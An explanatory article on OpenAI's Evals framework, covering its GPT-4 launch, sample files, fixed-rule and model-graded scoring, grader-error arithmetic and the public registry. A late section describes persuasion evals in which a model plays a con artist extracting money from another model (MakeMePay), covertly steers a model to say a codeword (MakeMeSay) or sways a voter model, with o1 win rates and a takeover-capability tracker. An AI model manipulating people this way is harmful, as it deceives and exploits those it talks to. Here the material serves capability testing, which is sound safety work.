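# OpenAI Evals: the open-source framework for evaluating language models

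## What OpenAI Evals is and why it was released with GPT-4

OpenAI Evals is a Python framework for writing and running tests of language models, together with a public collection of those tests. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published both on the code-hosting site GitHub on 14 March 2023, the day it released its GPT-4 model.

An eval is a test of a language model, or of a system built on one. It consists of a set of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. *Getting Started with OpenAI Evals* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example in which the input asks what year Obama first won the presidency and the reference answer is "2008". The framework sends the question to the model and marks the reply correct if it contains "2008".

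Each such item is called a sample, and an eval's score is usually the share of samples the model answers correctly. One eval in the same guide, on writing database queries, has 194 samples, so a model that got 150 right would score about 77 percent. For tasks with no fixed answer, such as writing a funny joke, the framework can have a language model grade the responses.

A developer who rewords a prompt or moves to a newer model can rerun the same samples and compare the scores. Without a fixed test, the developer has to try things by hand and judge by impression.

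### Three things called Evals

The name covers three separate things, and OpenAI's own pages do not always make clear which one they mean.

The framework is the code in the GitHub repository openai/evals. It loads the samples, queries the model, applies the scoring rule and reports the result. An early version of the project's front page, OpenAI's *Evals*, described it as a framework "for evaluating OpenAI models". The later version, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, broadens the description to language models in general and systems built on them.

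The registry is the collection of evals in the same repository, many of them contributed by the public. Developers can use the framework without using the registry. OpenAI says on its page for the installable package that they can build private evals from their own data without publishing any of it.

The hosted platform is a later, commercial product. According to OpenAI's guide, a customer describes a test through a web dashboard or an API (an interface through which programs call OpenAI's services) and uploads the test data, and OpenAI runs the test on its own machines. OpenAI scheduled the platform to close on 30 November 2026. The closure notice lists the dashboard, the API and their graders, but not the GitHub repository.

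### What OpenAI said at the launch

OpenAI announced Evals in *GPT-4*, its launch post for the model. The release seems to have been planned in advance, since the GitHub repository dates from 23 January 2023, seven weeks before the post.

According to the post, OpenAI's staff already used Evals to guide the development of their models, to find shortcomings and prevent regressions. A regression occurs when a new model fails at something the old one could do. Regressions are easy to miss when the new model is better on average, and rerunning a saved eval can catch them with little effort.

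OpenAI's customers were about to face the same problem, because the company said it would now release new model versions regularly. Developers who requested gpt-4 would get each new recommended version automatically. They could keep the launch version by requesting gpt-4-0314, but OpenAI promised to support it only until 14 June, three months after launch. Anyone building a product on GPT-4 therefore needed a way to measure the effects of each model change.

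Stripe, the payments company, was the only outside user OpenAI named. It used Evals alongside human evaluation to measure the accuracy of its GPT-powered documentation tool. OpenAI described this use in one sentence and gave no figures. The example is evidence that a company had found Evals usable before its public release, but it doesn't show how much Evals helped.

OpenAI also wanted anyone to be able to report shortcomings in its models. It hoped Evals would become "a vehicle to share and crowdsource benchmarks" (standard tests for comparing models) that covered as many kinds of failure as possible. To start, it supplied an eval of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong and invited people to submit their own evals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his launch thread, preserved on Thread Reader, that the release would "allow anyone to help improve our models".

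OpenAI also stood to gain from this. A developer who has found a task that GPT-4 fails, and has written down the right answers, has test data that the company would otherwise have to pay for. The release was partly a request for such data, and OpenAI was fairly open about that. On the early front page, it told contributors that its staff reviewed submissions when considering improvements to upcoming models, and it reserved the right to use the data to improve its service.

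### Evals and the published GPT-4 scores

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the framework in three sentences, as a tool for creating and running benchmarks "while inspecting performance sample by sample". According to the report, it works with existing benchmarks and can track models in deployment. OpenAI also promised more varied and harder tests over time.

Individual samples matter because an overall score doesn't show which questions a model got wrong or whether the errors have anything in common. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a suite of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which leaves about 1,900 wrong answers. Someone trying to improve the model, or deciding whether to rely on it, needs to look at the individual failures.

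It would be natural to assume that Evals also produced the scores that made GPT-4 famous, such as its result on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10 percent of test takers. OpenAI does not say so. Appendices A to G of the report go into some detail on method:

- For multiple-choice exams, the team showed the model worked examples, had it write an explanation and then extracted a letter.
- For essays, it hired one or two outside graders with experience of marking that kind of exam.
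- Casetext, a legal technology company, and Stanford's CodeX center ran the bar exam.
- For the translated versions of MMLU, the team took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable.

Nowhere in these appendices does OpenAI attribute a score to the Evals framework, and the essay marks plainly came from people.

The credits at the end of the report don't establish whether the benchmark figures came from Evals. OpenAI lists ten people under "OpenAI Evals library", with Alvin Wang as the overall Evals lead, and lists the people behind the capability evaluations separately, but three people, including Wang, are on both lists. Some of the figures may well have come from Evals or a related internal tool, but the documented claim is only that OpenAI used Evals to guide development.

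OpenAI also admits in Appendix A that it extracted the answer letter one way for most exam runs and another way for the rest, because of "code mismatches" it noticed only afterwards. It believed the effect on the results was minimal. That may be right, but outsiders can check this only if they have the code that ran the exams, which is a decent argument for sharing test code.

### Open tests for a closed model

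OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4. It said the model is a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, which it trained to predict text using public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power it used, how it built the dataset and the details of the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

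On launch day, Ben Schmidt, then an executive at the information cartography company Nomic AI, complained in a thread, *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. VentureBeat quoted David Picard, a researcher at the École des Ponts ParisTech, who asked OpenAI to change its name and said the report had "no technical information whatsoever". Fortune (2023) reported these complaints alongside those of Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $100 million when it was a non-profit and was unhappy to see it become a for-profit business. Nature, in *GPT-4 is here* (2023), reported that researchers were excited by the model but that many were frustrated by the secrecy.

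Picard's line is too strong, because the report has many pages on how OpenAI tested the model, including prompts, sampling settings and known flaws. The line is close to fair as a description of what the report includes about building such a model.

The more serious objection concerns research rather than the company's name. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told Fast Company Middle East that access to the training data is vital for other researchers. An article in The Verge, excerpted at downes.ca, included the related worry that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to develop safeguards against the threats that systems like GPT-4 pose.

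Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. In a passage quoted in Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, he argued that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if it is eventually going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent". OpenAI also committed in the technical report to independent auditing, and planned to give further details to selected third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

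Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, called the safety reason a "cop-out" in the same Fast Company article and attributed the secrecy entirely to competition. Sutskever may have come close to agreeing about GPT-4 itself. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) records a talk he gave on 26 April 2023, six weeks after the launch. In a clip from STVP (2024), the Stanford program behind the talk's lecture series, a speaker who appears to be Sutskever says that models are not yet capable enough for safety to drive the secrecy. The speaker says the field is in a "competitive phase" and that safety will become the reason later. If the speaker is Sutskever, he and Flick disagree mostly about future models. The safety argument might be sound for those models and still do little to justify withholding the size of GPT-4's dataset. OpenAI still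 had not disclosed that figure by May 2024, when Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of transparency among AI developers, gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosure of dataset size.

Evals was a limited form of openness. Anyone could read and change the testing code and write new tests, but developers could use GPT-4 itself only through OpenAI's paid API. The API had a waitlist for GPT-4 at launch, though for a limited time OpenAI offered access to people who contributed good evals.

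Even with open test code, outsiders also cannot check for contamination, which happens when test questions appear in a model's training data. A model may then do well from memory. OpenAI checked by searching the training data for 50-character fragments of test questions. It found matches for 25 percent of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on the full set and 65.6 percent on the problems without a match, so the effect there was small. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the search without the training data, so people who wrote evals from questions already on the internet had no direct way of knowing whether GPT-4 had been trained on them.

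### Earlier public projects

OpenAI had already left one public benchmark, BIG-bench, out of GPT-4's reported results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the model's training data.

BIG-bench, from 2022, was a shared benchmark of more than 200 tasks that researchers at many institutions wrote and submitted through GitHub. EleutherAI, an open research group, maintained an evaluation harness, a program that runs many existing benchmarks on different language models in the same way so that their scores can be compared. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) compared many developers' models across a wide range of uses and measured qualities such as fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy.

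Crowdsourced tests and open evaluation software already existed when OpenAI released Evals in March 2023. Evals added a quick way to write a new test, often with just a data file and a few settings, and a direct way to send OpenAI the tests its models failed. VIPS's *evals*, a teaching page from an engineering school, says that HELM is now broader in scope than Evals, but that Evals remains the reference toolkit for writing a new eval with little effort.

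## How an evaluation is written, run and scored

OpenAI said on the framework's early front page that people who used a ready-made template would need to supply only data and settings, not evaluation code, but that a good eval would still take careful thought. Its spider-sql eval supports both statements. The model being tested must turn a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of a database.

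### The two files

The samples go in a JSONL file, a text file in which every line is a separate record. Each record has a field named "input", which holds the prompt. For the simpler templates it also needs a field named "ideal", which holds the reference answer or a list of acceptable ones. Shortened, one of the 194 samples in spider-sql looks like this:

```
{"input": "[instructions, tables and columns] How many airlines do we have?",
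 "ideal": "SELECT count(*) FROM AIRLINES"}
```

In the real file, each record is on one line. The prompt has to list the tables and columns because the model has no access to the database. The questions come from Spider, a dataset that Tao Yu and colleagues published in 2018. OpenAI took the first ten questions for each database in the test set.

Writing samples by hand is slow, and OpenAI suggests in its guide that GPT-4 can produce them. The guide's demonstration shows why someone should read the results. GPT-4 returned five questions about a database of cars, but two were identical, asking for the average horsepower of cars made in the USA. The reference query for that question is also wrong, because it matches each car's ID number to a manufacturer's ID number, although nothing in the table definitions links the two. The query would average the wrong cars, so an eval that used it as the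 reference would penalize correct answers.

The settings file is in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration. Without its description and disclaimer, the entry for spider-sql is:

```
spider-sql:
  id: spider-sql.dev.v0
  metrics: [accuracy]

spider-sql.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.modelgraded.classify:ModelBasedClassify
  args:
    modelgraded_spec: sql
    eval_type: cot_classify
    samples_jsonl: sql/spider_sql.jsonl
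```

The first block links the eval's short name to a particular version. The second specifies the scoring class and the data file, and the other two settings determine which grading prompt the class uses and whether the grader reasons before it answers.

Full names follow the pattern name.split.version. In a name ending in "dev.v0", "dev" is the split, meaning the portion of the data in use, and "v0" is the version. OpenAI instructs authors to raise the version number whenever they change an eval, according to a copy of its instructions hosted by the software company Spice AI. Running the same name against the same model should give similar results each time. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a new score reflects a change in the model or the test.

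### A run and its log

The command `oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo spider-sql` runs the eval on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. In a March 2024 run that OpenAI reproduces in the guide, the framework ran the first 25 samples it drew, processing ten at a time, and finished in about 15 seconds. It reported 20 answers as correct and 5 as incorrect, for a score of 0.8.

It also saved a log with 75 rows, three for each sample: the model's query, the grader's reply and the resulting grade. The log matters more than usual because this eval doesn't run the SQL. A language model compares each query with the reference and decides whether the query is correct. OpenAI warns in the settings file that this grader may reject correct SQL or accept incorrect SQL.

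The five rejected queries suggest that it did reject some correct ones.

| Question | How the rejected query differed from the reference | Would the result differ? |
|---|---|---|
| How many countries are republics? | It counted every form of government with "Republic" in its name, where the reference wanted that exact word | Probably |
| What are the details of the document "Robbin CV"? | It added an unnecessary link to a table of templates | No, if every document has a template on file |
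| Which professionals live in Indiana or have done more than two treatments? | It used a single search with "or", where the reference merged two lists | No |
| Which continent is Anguilla in? | It looked up the country code AIA instead of the name | No, if the table uses standard codes |
| How many airlines are there? | It counted distinct names instead of rows | No, if no name appears twice |

If the last four answers and the 20 that passed were all correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 24 of 25 correctly, or 96 percent. OpenAI treats the unnecessary link as a real error that the eval caught, but the query, though untidy, probably returns the right row. OpenAI attributes a few of the other rejections to minor differences in syntax and suggests model grading as a possible remedy, even though spider-sql already uses it.

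A better remedy would be to run both queries on the database and compare the results. This can also fail, because a wrong query can return the right number by luck, but it would have settled most of the cases in the table.

### Scoring by fixed rules

For answers with little variation, the framework has basic templates that compare text by a fixed rule and need no second model.

Match passes a reply that begins with the reference answer. It suits multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't check where the answer ends, so if the reference is "B", a reply that starts with "Because" passes. "The answer is B" fails because it doesn't start with "B". A user on OpenAI's developer forum ran into this second problem or a similar one. The log for a Match eval contained the entry "picked": null, which means that the reply didn't begin with any accepted answer, and the framework counted it as a miss.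 The user wondered about removing those rows, but that would raise the score by deleting failures, some of which may have been real. It would be safer to read the replies and then tell the model in the prompt to give only the letter.

The Includes rule accepts any reply that contains the correct answer. If the correct answer is "B", it would accept "The answer is B". For the question about Obama's election, the reply only has to contain "2008", so Includes would also accept the wrong answer "It was 2012, not 2008".

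FuzzyMatch converts the model's reply and the reference answer to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". It then passes the reply if either text contains the other. This allows for differences in style, but it also passes "York" when the reference is "New York". Removing articles can cause errors too. If the reference is "vitamin A", it becomes "vitamin", so the reply "vitamin C" passes.

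These rules are easy to get backwards. Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a tutorial from a company that sells tools for running language model applications, mistakenly describes Match as checking whether the reference begins with the reply. Someone who wrote an evaluation based on that description would wrongly expect "Because" to fail.

Portkey also built its own eval, which asks a model to list the countries in a passage, and got an accuracy of 76 percent. It said the scoring rule, the test data or the model could explain the result. The scoring rule is a plausible cause because the eval uses the same check as Match, which would fail an answer that lists the right two countries in the opposite order to the reference.

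### Scoring with a language model

There are many ways to write the same SQL query, so a simple text comparison can't grade it reliably. Evals uses model grading for such tasks. The model under test first answers the question. The framework then inserts the question, the reference answer and the model's answer into a grading prompt and sends it to a grader model, which must reply with one of a few permitted choices. The framework finds the choice in the reply and converts it to a number. For spider-sql, "Correct" is worth 1 and "Incorrect" 0, and the score is the average. If the framework can't find a permitted choice, it records the grade as invalid and gives the answer the lowest available score.

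Other grading prompts offer different choices. Portkey describes one called "fact", which has five: the answer contains only some of the reference's details, contains all of them and more, contains the same details, contradicts the reference, or differs from it only in ways that don't affect the facts. Whoever writes the evaluation has to decide how to score each one. An answer that correctly gives half the details might deserve full marks in a test for false statements, but not in a test of summaries.

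The author also chooses when the grader explains itself:

- With `classify`, the grader gives only its choice.
- With `classify_cot`, it gives its choice and then explains it.
- With `cot_classify`, it reasons first and then chooses.

Spider-sql uses `cot_classify`, the recommended setting. Language models write their replies in order, so reasoning can improve a verdict only if it comes before the verdict. An explanation that comes afterwards may still help someone reading the log.

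The author can test the grader by running a meta-eval. A person labels each sample with the choice the grader should make, and the framework reports how often the grader's choice matches the label. According to Spice AI's instructions, this figure, called the metascore, should be close to 1.0. OpenAI's worked example grades jokes about fruit, and OpenAI says it pretended the jokes were funny when labeling them.

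A bad grader can still agree with most of the labels, though. If 90 of 100 labeled answers are correct, a grader that passes everything will get a metascore of 0.9 and be useless. It is better to measure separately how often the grader passes correct answers and how often it fails wrong ones.

### What grader errors do to a score

Let p be the model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and t the share of wrong answers that it fails. The framework will then report, on average:

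measured accuracy = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong but pass. With a grader where s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 0.63 + 0.06, or 69 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 80 percent scores 0.72 + 0.04, or 76 percent.

The grader's errors have shrunk the 10-point difference between the models to 7 points. They shrink any true difference by the same factor, s + t − 1, which is 0.7 here, so an author could miss a real improvement or regression.

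The 69 percent is close to the truth only because the grader's mistakes nearly cancel out. Out of 100 answers, it wrongly failed 7 and wrongly passed 6, so someone reading the individual samples to learn where the model goes wrong would be misled 13 times. How well the mistakes cancel also depends on the accuracy of the model being tested. This grader overstates any accuracy below two-thirds and understates any above it, so a model that is right 30 percent of the time would appear to be right 41 percent of the time.

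If the author has measured s and t on labeled samples, they can work out a model's true accuracy by subtracting 1 − t from the measured accuracy and dividing by s + t − 1. This assumes that s and t are the same for every model, which is a big assumption if one of the models is the grader itself. Suppose the grader catches only 60 percent of its own mistakes. If its true accuracy is 75 percent, its measured accuracy will be 77.5 percent, higher than that of the model whose true accuracy is 80 percent.

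OpenAI advises using a different model as the grader, for example GPT-4 to grade GPT-3.5. However, gpt-3.5-turbo is the only model named in the log of OpenAI's own demonstration, so it seems to have graded its own SQL.

Adding samples doesn't correct the grader's error. With the grader above, a model that is 80 percent accurate will still score about 76 percent on a million questions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends in *Define success criteria and build evaluations* that developers prefer many automatically graded questions to a few that people grade carefully. That is sensible advice for reducing random error, since 25 samples are too few to separate two similar models.

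### How reliable graders are and how to improve them

A commercial grader can make many mistakes and still meet its maker's target. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, tests its ready-made grading prompts on labeled data and aims for a precision of 70 to 90 percent, according to its *Pre-Built Evals*. Precision is the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are right, so at 70 percent, three in ten are wrong. The grader in the calculation above exceeds that range on the 70 percent model, where 63 of its 69 passes are right, a precision of 91 percent.

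A reference answer should help, because the grader then has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that simple shortcuts give high accuracy on popular multiple-choice benchmarks even without the questions. It proposes removing the options, letting the model answer freely and having a second language model compare the answer with the reference. Spider-sql is graded the same way, and its five rejections show that the comparison can still go wrong when two different texts mean the same thing.

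The choice of grader also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built its own evaluation software, Inspect. UK AISI's *model graded*, part of Inspect's documentation, explains how to use a more powerful grader or one trained for grading. A setting can also stop Inspect from defaulting to the model under test when nobody has named a grader.

Inspect can also combine the grades of several models. Suppose three graders each have s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel passes 97 percent of correct answers and fails 90 percent of wrong ones. The two models from the earlier example would then score 71 and 80 percent, close to their true scores. Real graders probably share many of their mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data, so the gain would be smaller. Someone still needs to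 check a sample of the grades by hand, as OpenAI recommends before any large run.

### Testing more than a bare model

In the simplest case, the framework sends a prompt to a model and scores the reply. Many products built on a model also look up documents, pass the output of one prompt to another or let the model use tools. Such a product may correctly answer questions that the model alone gets wrong, and a test of the model alone won't detect the difference.

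OpenAI therefore added completion functions. A completion function is code that accepts a prompt and returns a list of text answers, usually one. *The Completion Function Protocol*, Spice AI's copy of OpenAI's specification, imposes almost no other requirements. The code can run any steps between receiving the prompt and returning the answer, without changes to the samples or scoring rule.

In August 2024, a tutorial from a group called ML Team, *OpenAI Evals*, used this to measure the effect of looking things up. Its eval has questions such as whether Abraham Lincoln was born before Franklin Pierce, which the model must answer with Y or N. ML Team ran the same ten samples through three completion functions, all built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini:

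| System under test | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.8 | 326 |
| The model with birthdays looked up in a table | 1.0 | 838 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.0 | 5,366 |

Tokens are the chunks of text by which OpenAI charges. Looking up the dates fixed both errors, so adding reasoning multiplied the token count by more than six without improving the score, which was already perfect. The result is plausible, but it rests on two questions. The framework estimated the uncertainty of the first score at about 13 percentage points. It reported zero uncertainty for the perfect scores, which shouldn't be taken literally, because it estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, and any sample drawn from ten passes contains only passes.

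Completion functions also let the framework evaluate other companies' models. A post on the blog Thought Eddies connects Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to OpenAI Evals in a few dozen lines of Python. Part of that code moves the general instructions out of the prompt, because Anthropic's API takes them separately.

With a completion function, the prompt is part of the eval, and whoever wrote it probably had one kind of model in mind. The questions about presidents come with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which suits a chat model, but a model that has only learned to continue text might do better with a few worked examples. In a passage that Thought Eddies quotes, OpenAI said that completion functions encouraged eval authors to write prompts that favored some systems over others.

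OpenAI Evals addressed this by introducing solvers as a beta feature. With a solver, the eval supplies a task state, which contains a description of the task and any messages so far. The solver determines how to present this to the model and whether to use examples, tools or several attempts. Eval authors can then write the task once and put anything specific to a model or strategy in the solver. UK AISI credits OpenAI Evals with introducing both solvers and task states, and based Inspect's solvers on them.

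Separating the eval from the solver makes evals fairer to unusual systems, but it makes scores harder to compare because each score depends on both the model and the solver. A shared solver may suit one model better than another, and if each model has its own, one may score higher only because its developers spent longer on the solver.

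## The public registry: what was contributed and what it measured

OpenAI offered people who wrote evals for its registry a chance of early access to GPT-4 instead of payment, at a time when other developers had to join a waitlist.

Contributors opened a pull request on GitHub, a proposed change that a project's owners can accept ("merge") or refuse. OpenAI supplied a form for these requests. In early 2024, the GitHub user Linmj-Judy reproduced the form and dozens of pages of earlier submissions in *tasks and metrics for Biomedicine from lmj*, while adding biomedical evals to a separate copy of the repository.

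### The terms and the entry requirements

Contributors agreed to release their data and scoring logic under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse them with few conditions. They needed the right to upload the data, and OpenAI reserved the right to use it to improve its products. In return, OpenAI would give GPT-4 access to a limited number of people whose evals it merged. It warned that it had too many submissions to accept them all, and that meeting every requirement did not guarantee a merge or access. OpenAI was still advertising the offer on the front page after it added completion functions.

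A good eval, according to the form, had:

- a single theme, such as failures to reason about the physical world
- failures on a task that a human can do but GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo could not
- a clear right answer, or a full set of grading criteria
- at least 15 high-quality examples, a minimum that applied from 10 April 2023

The eval also had to "fail on GPT-4". Most contributors couldn't run GPT-4, so OpenAI told them to test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and then ran GPT-4 itself. It would probably reject an eval if GPT-4 scored above 90 percent. An eval with 15 samples could therefore get in if GPT-4 missed only two.

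At first, OpenAI approved only evals that used its existing scoring classes, but said it might consider custom ones later. On the later front page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI refused custom code and accepted only new grading prompts. It gave no reason there, but the reason may have been that staff can check a data file much faster than an unfamiliar program.

### What people sent

Many submissions came from people who knew a subject or language well:

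- For russian-verse, the model continues famous Russian poems with the next line.
- For icelandic-sentences-gec, it decides whether an Icelandic sentence contains a mistake. Half of the 200 sentences do, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent.
- For japanese_prime_minister, it names the prime minister with the longest total time in office, the second longest and so on.
- For cybersecurity-filepaths, it picks the one malicious file from a list of file locations on Windows computers.

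The last of these has 93 questions, each with one malicious file among 5, 10 or 20 harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.3 percent. Random guessing would score about 10 percent if the three list lengths are equally common, so the model did only somewhat better than chance. The contributor guessed from a few manual tests that GPT-4 might reach 80 percent, but needed access to the model to check.

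The quality of the reference answers varied. One contributor described walks on a flat plane, such as five miles north and then three miles east, and asked for the area each path encloses. All 17 reference answers are correct, even for paths that cross themselves several times. In another eval, Consensus Summary, the model has to summarize scientific claims without adding anything. One reference answer attributes the idea that taking zinc may reduce symptoms of depression to "all of these studies", but one of the five claims is only that zinc levels in the blood might be a marker of depression. A more careful summary could therefore lose marks.

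By May 2025, 447 people had made 669 commits (recorded changes) to the repository, according to Ecosyste.ms. That is an average of about 1.5 each, and the most active contributor made only 30. This is consistent with most people contributing one eval and not returning, though some fixed code instead.

The number of evals is harder to establish. Two third-party lists that Ecosyste.ms indexes cite more than 100 community contributions, without a date or a counting method. The true figure is probably higher, given the number of contributors.

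### What happens when the questions are failures

The ten logic puzzles that OpenAI supplied at launch are the simplest case. OpenAI chose puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong, so its score of zero doesn't show how often it solves logic puzzles in general.

Suppose a later model solves five of the ten. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 19 to 81 percent. Even at OpenAI's minimum of 15 samples, the standard error would be 13 points.

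More puzzles would narrow that range, but they wouldn't remove the effect of how OpenAI chose them. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an author keeps only the 20 questions that A missed, B will get about 16 of them right. A then scores 0 percent and B scores about 80 percent, although they are equally good.

The same selection can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't changed. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. If GPT-4 solves a puzzle half the time, and the author keeps the puzzle after seeing one failure, GPT-4 still has an even chance of solving it on the next run.

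OpenAI's 90 percent rule was a milder filter, because it applied to whole evals and left in questions that GPT-4 could answer. It still tilted the registry against GPT-4, and some evals passed by chance. If GPT-4 answers a type of question correctly 95 percent of the time, it will still miss at least two out of 15 in about one run in six.

The failures of rival models weren't collected in the same way as GPT-4's. This matters a lot to anyone who uses the registry to compare GPT-4 with a rival, but not much to a developer who wants a list of things to fix.

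### Test questions on the open internet

OpenAI asked contributors to paste at least five of their samples, with answers, into the pull request. For the smallest evals, that put a third of the test on a public web page. The pull request for the walking puzzles included 17. OpenAI kept the full data files in a separate store for large files, which made them less exposed, but anyone could download them. The pasted samples became part of the project's history, which is how they ended up in Linmj-Judy's copy.

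Training a model on these samples would contaminate the test. A company that gathers training data from the internet could easily pick them up by accident, and OpenAI had permission to use them.

How much this matters depends on the eval. The Russian poetry test checks whether a model remembers famous poems, so the model is supposed to have seen the text. In the walking puzzles, a model that remembered the answers could skip the spatial reasoning that the author wanted to test. A short program could fix this by generating new walks and calculating their areas, but nobody can generate an expert's judgments about suspicious files this way.

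### Regression tests, and whether the registry changed a model

The registry makes more sense as a set of regression tests, because those don't have to represent a whole field. But a test made only of questions a model fails can't reveal a regression in that model, because a score of zero can't fall. The ten logic puzzles were therefore no use for this with GPT-4, but once a later model solves them, its developers can check whether the next one still does. Evals that GPT-4 partly passed could reveal regressions immediately. Leaked answers are a problem here too, since a model can keep repeating them after its ability has declined.

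On its page for the installable package, OpenAI still tells contributors that its staff review their evals when considering model improvements. But OpenAI names no contributed eval that changed a model, either there, in the launch post or on the front pages. There is no direct evidence that any did, but OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its models, so some may have. Rising scores on the registry wouldn't show that a contributed eval had changed a model, because later models improved at most things. To show that, OpenAI would have to name the eval, describe what it changed as a result and report the effect on new questions of the same kind.

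### Games between models

By late 2023, the registry also held more elaborate evals that needed their own code. In Bugged Tools, a model works on a task with tools that sometimes return wrong results, and must report when they do. The scoring counts false alarms as well as missed bugs, so a model can't do well by reporting a bug every time. Schelling Point measures how often copies of a model pick the same word from a list without communicating.

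Three others test persuasion. In Ballots, an "influencer" model tries to change how a "voter" model votes on a ballot measure. The long version used about 2.5 million tokens with GPT-4 in both roles, which would have cost at least $75 at OpenAI's launch price of $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens.

In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and talks to a second model, the mark, which has $100 and can donate some, all or none of it. *Make Me Pay* documents a version of the test for UK AISI's Inspect software. How often the mark pays and how much it pays can give very different impressions. For example, a con artist that gets $2 in every conversation succeeds 100 percent of the time but collects 2 percent of the money.

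In MakeMeSay, the model under test gets a secret codeword and has to get another model to say it. It loses if it says the word first, and it doesn't win if the other model guesses what the codeword was.

OpenAI used these persuasion games in its own safety testing. OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. The documentation for a later version of MakeMeSay quotes the card's results:

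| Model | Share of MakeMeSay games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% |
| o1-mini | 40% |
| o1 | 40% |

Each model played 32 games with each of 50 codewords, for 1,600 in total. The games aren't fully independent, because some codewords are easier to slip into a conversation than others. If they were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the gap between o1 and GPT-4o would be far too large to be chance. If the codeword alone decided the result, there would effectively be only 50 observations, and the standard error would be about 7 points. Whoever wrote the later version played 20 games and won 35 percent of them, with a standard error of 11 points, which is consistent with a true win rate of 30 or 40 percent.

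OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion. It found that o1's written arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones on the same topics, but no better than those of top human writers. This is better evidence of how o1 might persuade people than its results in MakeMeSay or MakeMePay, because winning either game depends on how easily a second model is fooled. A person with $100 of real money may be much harder to fool, or may be fooled by different things.

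OpenAI also included MakeMePay in its system card for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

As of April 2026, MakeMeSay was still listed on TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* page, which tracks AI abilities relevant to a takeover. The site chose it mainly because OpenAI had adopted it, and acknowledged that persuasion tests need further development. The best result listed was 60 percent, for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is comparable with o1's 40 percent only if both models played against the same opponent with the same codewords. The site hadn't updated the page for 13 months, so the listing is weak evidence that MakeMeSay is still used.

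The evals that OpenAI demonstrably used to assess its models' risks were therefore ones with custom code, which it was refusing from the public.

### Contributions slow down

OpenAI merged 68 pull requests in the year to November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / evals issue stats*. The index covers only part of the repository's history, so the real number may be higher. After that month, contributions almost stopped, although the project kept gaining stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

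| Date | Contributors | Stars | Latest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 440 | 14,588 | Last package release on 1 May 2024 |
| May 2025 | – | 16,057 | Last change on 18 December 2024 |
| February 2026 | – | 17,907 | Last commit about three months earlier |
| November 2026 | 442 | about 19,800 | No changes in the latest week |

The two contributor counts come from the security company Snyk's page on OpenAI's package and the tracking site Star History's page on OpenAI's repository. If both sites counted in the same way, the project gained two contributors in two years. SourcePulse's *evals by openai* recorded 12 pull requests in 30 days in early 2026, so some people were still trying to contribute. The package was still at its May 2024 version in November 2026.

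Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to publish benchmarks elsewhere. In April 2024, it created *simple-evals*, a small library meant to make the accuracy figures it published with new models transparent. It had not used Evals to do this for GPT-4's launch scores. By July 2025, the library held nine benchmarks, including MMLU and four of OpenAI's own: HumanEval for programming, SimpleQA for short factual questions, BrowseComp for web browsing and HealthBench for health.

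OpenAI said that its newer library, simple-evals, was not a replacement for the registry, which it described as a comprehensive collection. Unlike the registry, simple-evals was closed to new evals. By May 2025 its repository had 11 commits from seven people, according to Ecosyste.ms.

OpenAI also used one simple style of prompt throughout, because scores are sensitive to wording. But for rival models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it listed reported scores and gave the prompt as "unknown", so the comparisons in its table are only approximate. Test code can also affect scores. In January 2024, a change to the registry's code for MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, brought the score to 59.6 percent, above the 56.8 percent in the original MMMU paper.

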